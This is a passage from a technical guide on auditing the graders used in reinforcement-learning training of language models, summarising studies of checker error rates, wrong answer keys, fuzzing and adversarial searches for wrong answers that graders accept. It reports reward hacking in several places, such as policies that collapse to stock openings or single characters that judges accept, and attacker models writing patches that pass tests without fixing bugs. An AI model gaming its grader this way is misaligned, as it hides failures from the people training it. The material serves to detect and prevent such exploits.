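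The difference can be much larger for rollouts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures were correlated at 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts. At that correlation, 800 rollouts from 100 prompts give about as much information on the failure rate as 170 independent answers. Labeling one or two answers to each of several hundred prompts is better than labeling eight answers to each of a few dozen.

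Running the grader first can save labelling work. Suppose a team samples 3,000 answers, the grader accepts 405, and experts label all of these plus a random 400 of the 2,595 rejected ones. The team can then estimate the full table by multiplying the counts from the 400 by 2,595/400. But with the error rates in the example, only about five of the 400 would be correct answers, so the estimated false negative rate would be very uncertain. This design suits a team mainly concerned with false positives.

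### Testing graded scores and repeated grading

A two-by-two table requires a pass mark, which a grader that gives partial credit may not have. GRPO also compares the answers to one prompt with each other, so how the grader ranks them matters more than any pass mark. OpenAI recommends checking this ranking. If experts prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3, the judge's scores should follow the same order.

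A grader's agreement with expert rankings can be measured over all pairs of answers to the same prompt that experts rank differently. The measure is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the better answer higher, with ties counting as half. Of three explanations from the Copernicus rubric, experts would probably rank the accurate one first, the vague "All data is protected with encryption" second and the false claim about encryption in transit last. The rubric gives them 1.0, 0.25 and 0.5, so it orders two of the three pairs correctly. For a pass/fail grader, the same measure over pairs of one right and one wrong answer equals (1 + J)/2, or 92.5% in the example above. The measure can therefore compare graders that award partial credit with graders that don't.

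A grader can rank answers correctly and still put unreasonable distances between their scores, so it also helps to check whether answers that experts consider equally good receive the same score.

If the grader is a language model, part of the difference between two scores may be chance. Grading the same 100 answers five times each, with the exact settings planned for training, shows how much the scores vary by chance. On OpenAI's service, a team that uses a reasoning model as the grader cannot adjust the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. The team therefore has to measure the variation and either accept it or average several gradings.

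Even modest instability affects many groups. Suppose a judge gives its usual score seven times out of eight and is one level off the rest of the time. In a group of eight equally good answers, the chance that at least one gets an unusual score is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or 66%. In most such groups, GRPO would then reinforce some answers and discourage others even though all eight are equally good. Repeated grading does not detect consistent mistakes, however, because a judge that accepts the same wrong answer five times out of five is perfectly stable.

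### How often maths checkers reject right answers

Published audits mostly concern maths, where the answer key is short and the grader is often a program. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided human labelling by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer must therefore be a false negative. Xin tested each of four configurations only on the answer forms it is supposed to handle.

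| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's text normaliser | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of text, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Crashes (all failures) |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

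The two settings of Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, disagreed on half of the answers, so a team that reports its checker's name but not the setting leaves out important information. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade overtakes the text normaliser.

The error rates in a training run would differ from these percentages, because a real model does not produce each kind of rewriting as often as Xin's test did. The test is most useful for finding faults that are easy to fix. The same approach would work for Copernicus, where "Yes" and "yes " should count as "yes".

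Xin also recorded crashes separately from rejections. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten answers but accepted all the others, so its developers need to prevent crashes, and loosening the comparison would not help.

The cascade had a more serious fault with wrong answers. Xin created wrong answers by changing the reference answer by one. The cascade rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, because it allows a relative error of 0.01%. The false positive rate on this test averaged 16%, but it was 0% for the smaller answers and 100% for the larger ones. Breaking error rates down by properties of the prompt and answer can reveal such patterns.

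Huang and colleagues measured grader errors on actual model answers. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label them. Two people checked 1,000 of its labels, including some on science questions, and agreement between GPT-4o and the human labels averaged a kappa of 0.93. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three rule-based checkers accepted 78% to 95% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted only 35% to 58%. One typical error was rejecting 45° when the answer key gave π/4, which is the same angle.

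These checkers had a precision of at least 98%, meaning that at least 98% of the answers they accepted were right. Precision depends on the model as well as the checker. If 80% of the answers in a test are right, a checker with 99% precision that accepts 88% of the right answers also accepts 3.6% of the wrong ones (its false positive rate). If those rates held for a model that is right only 10% of the time, the checker's precision would be 73%. A high published precision therefore doesn't guarantee high precision on a model much weaker than the one tested.

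In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejected answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and graded the answers with a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. It rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models independently judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, to be right. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, such as "odd" where the key had "any odd number of participants".

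The 38% in *TinyV* is the share of rejected answers that were right, although the abstract presents it as a share of all the model's answers. The false negative rate is a different figure because it also depends on how many right answers the checker accepted. With the 87,000 right answers it rejected and an assumed 700,000 it accepted, the rate would be 87,000/787,000, or 11%.

### What re-checking rejected answers gains

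Since rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, a language model can be used to re-check only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues added a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters to Math-Verify in this way. On one dataset, this reduced the share of right answers that were rejected from 6.5% to 3.2%, but raised the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 0.5% to 1.4%.

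The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, and its average score on six maths benchmarks reached 57.3 with the combined grader and 55.0 with the rules alone. Training took 25.7% longer with the combined grader.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better grader. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Despite these better audit results, it was worse for training. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the grader accepted.

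| Grader in training | Maths (DeepScaleR data) | Maths (Skywork-OR1 data) | Science (WebInstruct-Verified data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and the researchers' fine-tuned grader | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The scores come from the best point in each run, so they do not show the later collapse. Even at that point, training with the researchers' own grader left the model slightly worse on science questions than no training. The other fine-tuned grader, general-verifier, had better audit results and also produced better models, so the results do not show that audit accuracy is harmful or irrelevant. The audit did not test for the weakness that the policy learned to exploit, because few ordinary answers consist of a single bracket. A team therefore also has to search deliberately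 for wrong answers that the grader accepts.

Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to re-check rejected answers. It added 6% overhead to training and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2 to 60.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, which the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Prime Verifier graded the final results on those three, and it may have hidden some improvement by rejecting right answers. However, the researchers had chosen training questions on which Prime Verifier was known to make false rejections, and a typical dataset would have fewer of them to correct. Gupta and Joshi add that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.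 Re-checking seems worthwhile when an audit finds many false rejections, but a team should measure the combined grader's false positive rate before using it.

### Errors in the answer key

All these audits treat the answer key as correct. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4o whether an answer was equivalent to the key and told it not to solve the problem. The audits' error rates therefore measure only how well the checker compares answers with the key, and a perfect checker can still reward wrong answers if the key is wrong.

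To separate the two causes, labellers should first decide whether an answer is right without seeing the key, and then check whether it matches the key.

| Is the answer right? | Does it match the key? | Grader's verdict | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rejects | Checker |
| Yes | No | Rejects | Key is wrong or incomplete |
| No | Yes | Accepts | Key |
| No | No | Accepts | Checker |

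An incomplete answer key, such as the one for Microsoft's arithmetic puzzle, does little harm if code can test the answer directly. A better checker can't fix a wrong key, because it only rewards the wrong answer more reliably. If five of eight answers are right and one of the others matches the wrong key, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and training discourages the five right ones. If none of the eight matches, the prompt provides no training signal.

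Such errors are common enough to check for. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database queries. In *VeRA*, experts checked 2,299 problems that the system had made harder, and their answers. Only 1,733 passed at first, and another 454 passed after repairs. Generated data therefore needs at least as much checking as data written by people.

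When experts cannot re-solve every problem, the model's answers can help them choose which to check. If most of the eight answers to a prompt agree and contradict the key, that prompt should be among the first an expert examines. The model will sometimes be consistently wrong, so majority agreement justifies checking the key but not replacing it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of wrong keys in which verifying the labels again was the only remedy that worked.

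When a grader disagrees with a trusted label, it is sometimes unclear which is wrong. *Theoria* (2026), a system that checks informal reasoning, certified 105 answers to difficult exam questions, and 96 of them matched the answer key. Its developers considered the other nine defensible because they differed from the key in convention, interpretation or the way the final answer was extracted. That reading was deliberately generous, so fewer than 105 answers may be right. For training, it would be better to remove the ambiguity by stating the required convention in the prompt or listing every acceptable answer in the key.

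## Searching for wrong answers that the grader accepts

A random sample of a model's answers can easily miss a flaw that training will later amplify. Suppose 1% of the untrained model's answers are wrong but share a feature that makes the grader accept them. A reviewer who reads 60 random answers has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of seeing none of them. By the formula used to size the audit set, the reviewer would have to read about 300 answers to cut that risk to 5%, or almost 3,000 if the feature occurs only once in 1,000 answers.

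In the earlier example of 12,000 rollouts, about 120 would have this feature even if it never became more common. It probably would, because the grader rewards it.

A team therefore also has to produce wrong answers on purpose and see which ones pass. Each one that passes points to something that needs fixing, but the share that passes is not a false positive rate for the training run, because the tester chose the answers.

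### Common weaknesses

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, lists eleven programming mistakes in graders for maths, code and tool calls (structured requests to other software). Most of them, like the known flaws of model judges, come down to a few general weaknesses:

| What the grader relies on | Wrong answers that can pass |
|---|---|
| A judge's overall impression | Empty answers and stock phrases that announce a solution |
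| Finding the reference somewhere in the text | Answers that mention the right value but conclude something else |
| The form of the answer | Well-formed answers with the wrong content |
| A numerical tolerance | Values that are close but wrong |
| A few known tests | Programs that work only on the tested inputs |
| Something the answer can influence, such as printed output | Answers that imitate the sign of success |

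Stricter rules help with the other weaknesses, but they do little good if a program can change its own tests or score. Fixing this last weakness requires running the grader where the program cannot access it.

### Answers with no content

The easiest test is to submit answers that contain nothing useful, such as a blank, a punctuation mark, an opening phrase, the required format with empty fields, or a good answer to a different question. Nobody has to label these answers, because they are chosen to be wrong. Ten of them for each of 50 prompts require only 500 gradings.

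Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered how badly judges can fail this test when one of their training runs collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). The policy's answers shrank to stock openings such as "Solution", fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments) long. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them even though its prompt included the reference answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, a single phrase eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

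The researchers then tried ten strings without content on a range of judges, using five datasets of maths and general questions:

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one string on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
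| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant. An ordinary audit would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human labels on normal answers at a kappa of 0.88, close to the best result in the study.

Some obvious defences against empty answers proved unreliable. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy with resistance to empty answers, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more of them. Having the judge reason before each verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt lowered the 72-billion model's rate from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of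 competition maths problems. On general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and Zhao and colleagues caution that a judge often needs to see the question there.

Adding the question and the verdict to the Copernicus judge's prompt, as suggested earlier, might make the judge more likely to accept an empty explanation. The team should run this test before and after the change and compare the judge's own score, not its average with the verdict score.

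### Altered right answers

The audit set already contains some correct answers that a person made wrong by changing one thing. A script can produce hundreds more. For Copernicus, it could swap "at rest" and "in transit", remove a "not", or insert a certificate that the policy does not mention. Someone should check a sample, since some changes leave the answer correct.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied this method to 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. A program generated 780 altered outputs without a language model by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting them short or replacing values. The graders of 35 tasks accepted nothing clearly wrong beyond their stated precision. Four others accepted outputs that were distorted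 beyond it. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it accepted a table whose optimum locations were not numbers.

Rajan also had an AI agent attack the graders for an hour per task. It finished 61 tasks and didn't beat the grader on any of them, though they included four of the five tasks with faulty graders. Systematically altering answers also finds loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads, which an attacker looking for a shortcut to a full score can miss.

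### Comparing two graders

If a stricter grader exists, even one too slow for training, it can grade the same answers as the planned grader. Experts then need to read only the answers that the planned grader accepts and the stricter one rejects, although they will miss any wrong answer that both graders accept.

Ray compared existing maths checkers in this way. Out of 60 wrong answers, Math-Verify accepted ten, all of which contained the right value in prose but didn't mark it as the final answer. A checker that required a marked final answer accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 right answers. The ten count as errors if the prompt requires a marked final answer, but may not for other tasks.

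The same experiment gives another reason to count unreadable answers separately. A checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it would reject a readable call with the wrong content.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing automates the search. A program generates many deliberately awkward answers, sends them to the grader and records each verdict. Ray wrote faulty graders for simple maths, tool calls and short programs, and paired each with a strict version. Over ten runs with different random samples, the faulty graders accepted on average 83% of the wrong answers for maths, 87% for tool calls and 56% for programs, while the strict graders accepted none.

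Adding one check at a time shows what each contributes. For tool calls, the results were:

| Checks in place | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields present | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct argument values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the call itself | 0 |

The order of the checks affects these figures, because each figure counts only the errors that earlier checks missed. In maths, a check for contradictory answers removed nothing once the grader required a marked final answer, but it might still help in another grader.

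A fuzzer can also reuse the exploits it finds. Ray's fuzzer kept the wrong answers that passed the faulty grader but failed the strict one, then altered them to make new cases. After one round of this, every new case exposed a flaw. In another test, random draws from a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 maths trials and all 100 tool-call trials.

Ray planted these flaws deliberately and designed test cases to match them, so the high rates do not measure how common such flaws are in practice. The strict graders' zero rates apply only to the generated cases. Ray did not train a language model, but a simple learning algorithm that chose among answer templates drifted towards the exploits. On maths, its final reward from the faulty grader was 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 17% of its answers.

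### Sampling many answers before training

Templates cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Sampling answers from the model can reveal others, and the grader's scores can narrow down which answers to read. Suppose a team samples 64 answers to each of 30 difficult prompts and reads the two highest-scoring answers to each. It reads 60 answers, as in the random sample above, but selects them from 1,920. A flaw that occurs in 1% of answers should appear among the samples for about 14 of the 30 prompts. If answers with the flaw score high and right answers are rare, the team will probably see it.

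The method works less well on easy prompts, where many right answers also get the top score and make the wrong ones hard to find. A stricter grader can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used one to predict where a training run would reward wrong code, then ran the training to test the prediction.

The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each exercise. An exercise's "leakiness" was the share of programs that failed the extended tests among those that passed the original ones. If ten of the 16 programs passed MBPP and four of those failed MBPP+, the leakiness was 40%.

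Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using the original tests as the grader in one version and the extended tests in the other. Both versions used the same 250 exercises, settings and amount of compute, and each was trained five times, with 400 steps per run. Zhang specified the main analyses in advance and scored both versions on 292 other exercises with extended tests.

The audit predicted well on which exercises the grader would reward suspect programs. On exercises the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The rank correlation between an exercise's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that failed the extended tests was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

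Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but the model trained with them did no better on the held-out exercises. It scored 0.20 points lower than the other model (90% interval: 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher). Most of the extra reward therefore came from easier grading, and training reward overstated the model's performance.

Failing the extended tests did not always mean that a program was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that failed these tests and confirmed 47.6% as wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. The estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang found more of these causes, so it is worth reading the disagreements between graders before blaming the weaker one.

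The small difference on held-out exercises does not show that weak tests are harmless. Training raised accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by 1.6 to 1.7 on the others, so there was little improvement to lose. The upper limit on the damage, about 0.75 points, is roughly a third of the average gain. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were short, so results could differ for larger models or longer tasks.

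The kind of error probably mattered too. In about 12% of the groups with an accepted program, every accepted program failed the extended tests, so training did reinforce suspect code. But these programs had little in common. In the largest cluster of confirmed errors, all 55 programs were different, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. The share of suspect programs did not grow during training. It also did not grow in later 800-step runs with the two other models, though for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. A trick that the policy could repeat on every prompt might have had a very different effect.

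The audit is most useful to a team preparing a run as a list of exercises to repair. The 18 worst exercises accounted for about half of the rewarded programs that failed the extended tests, though some of those exercises had faulty extra tests. A clean result is weaker evidence when the grader accepted few programs. If it accepted four and none failed the extended tests, the true leakiness could still be 53%, by the same formula used for the audit set.

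### Using a model to attack the grader

The most expensive method is to give a capable model the task and tell it to find wrong answers that the grader accepts. The model can be shown only what the policy will see, or also the grader's code and reference answer. Showing it the code and reference answer uncovers more flaws but is less like training.

Rajan used the full version on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task has tests and the fix that the project's developers adopted. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran each patch against the tests, and another model wrote small programs to check whether the patches that passed behaved differently from the developers'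 fix.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the tests for 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs, or 32.0% when the model did not see the developers' fix. The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests, so auditors should name the model they used and run it more than once.

Different behaviour is also not always wrong, because a bug can have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Some supposed exploits reproduced the developers' fix, including 28 of the 91 passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing it. The first version of Rajan's paper reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it did not check for such patches and counted three tasks on which only the correct fix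 had passed.

An attack shows which wrong answers a grader accepts, but a policy may exploit far fewer of them. Rajan also examined 873 patches from a coding agent's training data, all of which had passed their tests. About 19% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the task description, and model reviewers judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A similar check of another training set gave 5.4%. These figures are rough, because no person labelled the cases and two reviewing models agreed only moderately, but they suggest that ordinary training data contained wrong fixes that the tests had accepted.

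*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the attack on model judges. Its program builds short texts from words that the judge model rates as likely to come next, submits each text in place of an answer, and keeps those that change the verdict from "No" to "Yes". These texts are more relevant to training than random gibberish because a policy could plausibly write them.

The researchers tested six general-purpose judges on four datasets. In 22 of the 24 judge-dataset pairs, at least one of the collected texts fooled the judge on more than 90% of the prompts. This is a worst case, since the collections were large and each text replaced the whole answer. A typical text fooled the judge on about 30% of prompts. When the researchers instead added the texts to an existing wrong solution, they fooled Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge, 58.1% of the time on average, Llama-3.2-3B 27.5%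 of the time, and the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tried the ten strings from Zhao and colleagues. Omni-Judge and general-verifier rejected nearly all of them, although Zhao and colleagues had measured acceptance rates of up to 54% and 87% for the same two judges. Different prompts or ways of reading the verdict may explain the discrepancy. Published results for a judge therefore can't replace testing it with the exact prompt and settings planned for training.

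### Repairing the grader

The team should add each exploit the search finds to a permanent collection of test cases, along with the prompt and a note on why the answer is wrong. After repairing the grader, the team needs to check that it rejects that answer and new answers of the same kind, and that it still accepts correct ones.

A grader repaired against known exploits can still fail on others. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge on texts that had fooled it. Its false positive rate fell from 99.1% to zero on texts from the same collection, but rose from 30.4% to 32.3% on texts found with other model families. When the researchers instead chose the training examples evenly from nine kinds of text, the rate on texts from other model families fell to 10.0%. They then ran a new search and found 3,954 more texts, which still fooled the grader in 12.3% of attempts.

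Zhao and colleagues repaired a judge by adding 20,000 wrong answers to its training data, each just the first sentence of a model's solution. The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten strings only 0.1% of the time on average, though none of them had appeared in its training data. On the larger collections from Li and colleagues, it still accepted wrong answers for 2% to 10% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Part of the collection therefore has to stay hidden from whoever repairs the judge, as with the audit set, and a new search should follow each major change.

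Filtering can replace retraining for some judges. Removing texts with special symbols, role markers or words such as "answer" cut the rate for the original Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because that judge also accepted ordinary phrases.

Repairing a judge can be worthwhile even if the repair is imperfect. Li and colleagues trained policies with Qwen3-30B as the judge, ten times on each of two maths datasets. With the original judge, five runs on one dataset and three on the other collapsed into producing wrong answers that it accepted. No runs collapsed this way with the repaired judge. Gupta and Joshi report that 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, which the easiest test to run in this section checks for.

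A repair that blocks exploits can also make the grader reject correct answers, so each repair needs a test on correct answers. This risk is considerable when a model writes the new checks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block incorrect patches that had passed. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the developers' own fix failed 65. Using those 65 tests in training would have penalised a correct solution.

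Asking a model whether a repair works is also risky. In Rajan's experiment, a model judge classified seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan therefore requires each new test to pass on the reference solution and fail on the exploit, and counts a crash as a failure. With this rule, a later version of the procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

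A new grader should at least accept the reference solution, but it may still reject other correct solutions. The old and new graders should both grade all the right answers in the audit set, including those with unusual wording, and someone should read every answer that only the new grader rejects. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on 500 human-labeled answers. Their repaired judge had a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a judge trained without the added wrong answers, so the repair barely reduced ordinary accuracy.

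Some repairs involve a trade-off. Suppose a new rule lowers the false positive rate of the grader in the earlier audit from 5% to 2% but raises its false negative rate from 10% to 18% (invented figures). The grader is worse as measured by J, which falls from 0.85 to 0.80. But if 10% of the model's answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 33% to 18%. The stricter grader is the better choice if the policy could learn to produce the wrong answers that the new rule blocks. If those wrong answers have no common pattern, the harm from rejecting more right answers might outweigh the benefit of the rule.

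## Which grader errors a training run tolerates

Making a grader accept fewer wrong answers often makes it reject more right ones, so a team needs to know which error does more harm in training. Random errors, whose likelihood depends only on whether the answer is right, usually just slow training. But if the grader always accepts one kind of wrong answer that the policy can learn to write, training can ruin the model, even when such answers are rare at first.

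### How random errors weaken the training signal

A right answer scores 1 unless the grader wrongly rejects it, so its average score is 1 − n, where n is the false negative rate. A wrong answer scores 1 only if the grader wrongly accepts it, so its average score is the false positive rate, f. The gap between the two averages is 1 − n − f, which is J. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

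$$E[r \mid c] = f + Jc$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score. If a share p of the answers is right, that mean is f + Jp on average, which leaves

$$f + Jc - (f + Jp) = J(c - p)$$

The false positive rate cancels because it raises the average score of right and wrong answers equally. A perfect grader would give c − p, so random errors multiply the signal by J. The grader from the earlier audit has a J of 0.85. If the model is right 10% of the time, a right answer scores on average 0.765 above the mean instead of 0.9, and a wrong one 0.085 below it instead of 0.1.

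GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the grader's scores, σ, so graders with the same J no longer give the same signal. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is J/σ. The next table gives this gap for groups of eight, as a percentage of the gap under a perfect grader, when the model is again right 10% of the time.

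| Grader's errors (invented) | J | Wrong share of accepted answers | Signal without the division | Signal with the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% false negatives | 0.85 | 0% | 85% | 87% |
| 5% false positives, 10% false negatives | 0.85 | 33% | 85% | 82% |
| 15% false positives | 0.85 | 57% | 85% | 75% |

False positives cost more here because wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one.

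The derivation assumes pass/fail scores and error rates that are the same for every prompt and answer. The last column also requires that mistakes on different answers be independent. Under these assumptions, the sign of J decides the direction of learning:

- **J above zero:** right answers get higher advantages on average, and accuracy rises, provided the model is sometimes right to begin with.
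- **J at zero:** right and wrong answers score the same on average, so training has no systematic effect on accuracy.
- **J below zero:** the grader favours wrong answers, and training makes the model worse.

From this, Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. At a J of 0.5, for example, training would need roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy.

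The conclusion does not hold if training includes a KL penalty, which is commonly added to keep the policy close to the starting model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward signal. A lower J weakens that signal, so accuracy settles at a lower level, and more steps do not raise it.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, in groups of eight and without a KL penalty. They took the unit tests' verdicts as the truth and flipped some at random to obtain each value of J. Every setting ran five times for 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems at the first attempt, and the trained models did as follows:

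| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the runs were too short to show whether a model trained with a J of 0.3 would eventually catch up. At a J of −0.1, the model collapsed surprisingly fast for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that the answers grew too long and that the training software gave the truncated ones a 0, which would have lowered J further.

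At a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formulas for the last phase of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that training finishes faster with a grader that makes no false negatives. The start of training offers a better explanation. When a model is right 12.8% of the time, a grader with only false negatives gives a signal about 25% stronger, in groups of eight, than one with only false positives.

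Higher error rates did surprisingly little harm in another coding experiment. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP exercises and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. In some groups, chosen at random, they reversed every test result for every program. The clean runs reached an average score of 0.890 on 90 other exercises. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered this by less than 1 percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 40% the score fell substantially. The uncertainty is larger than these differences: at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. (Gupta and Joshi give the limit of tolerance as 15%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.)

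Tolerating randomly reversed groups of scores is less impressive than it sounds. Reversing every score in a group changes the sign of every advantage, so the group pushes the model in the wrong direction. The other groups still push in the right direction, and each time a prompt comes up again, a new random draw decides whether its scores are reversed. If 20% of groups are reversed, they cancel the push from another 20%, which leaves the average push at 60% of its normal strength. A real grader hardly ever accepts all the wrong answers to a prompt, rejects all the right ones, and then grades the same prompt perfectly on the next pass.

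Errors on individual answers did more damage. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of 10% of individual programs or 10% of individual tests, the best score fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. The training also penalised answers without a code block, and the noise did not affect this penalty, so some of the improvement under noise may come from learning the format.

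In maths, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the scores for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% after clean training. With 50% flipped, it did not learn, as the theory predicts for a J of zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. The theory describes the average update and does not explain this collapse. Each flipped question produces a full-sized update in the wrong direction, and some models may be less able to recover from those updates.

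Results for Qwen models on older maths benchmarks also need caution. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random scores, compared with 29.1 points when trained with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, whereas Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but we cannot use a model that improves with random scores to measure how much noise a training run tolerates.

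El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) reported much less reassuring results, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise. Independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a KL penalty, so a slower run could not catch up. They also omitted ratio clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring it in a short test raised the result of noisy training by about 6 points. Some of the loss therefore came from the setup, but many real projects also have a fixed budget and a KL penalty.

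### How an exploitable error spreads

An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Its rate before training is a poor guide to the harm it will do. In an invented example, 1% of the model's answers contain a certain phrase, and the grader accepts all of these even though they are wrong. The other 99% are honest attempts, which the grader always judges correctly, and 40% of them are right. The grader's false positive rate is then 1.7%, its false negative rate is zero and J is 0.98. Random errors at these rates would slow training by about 2%.

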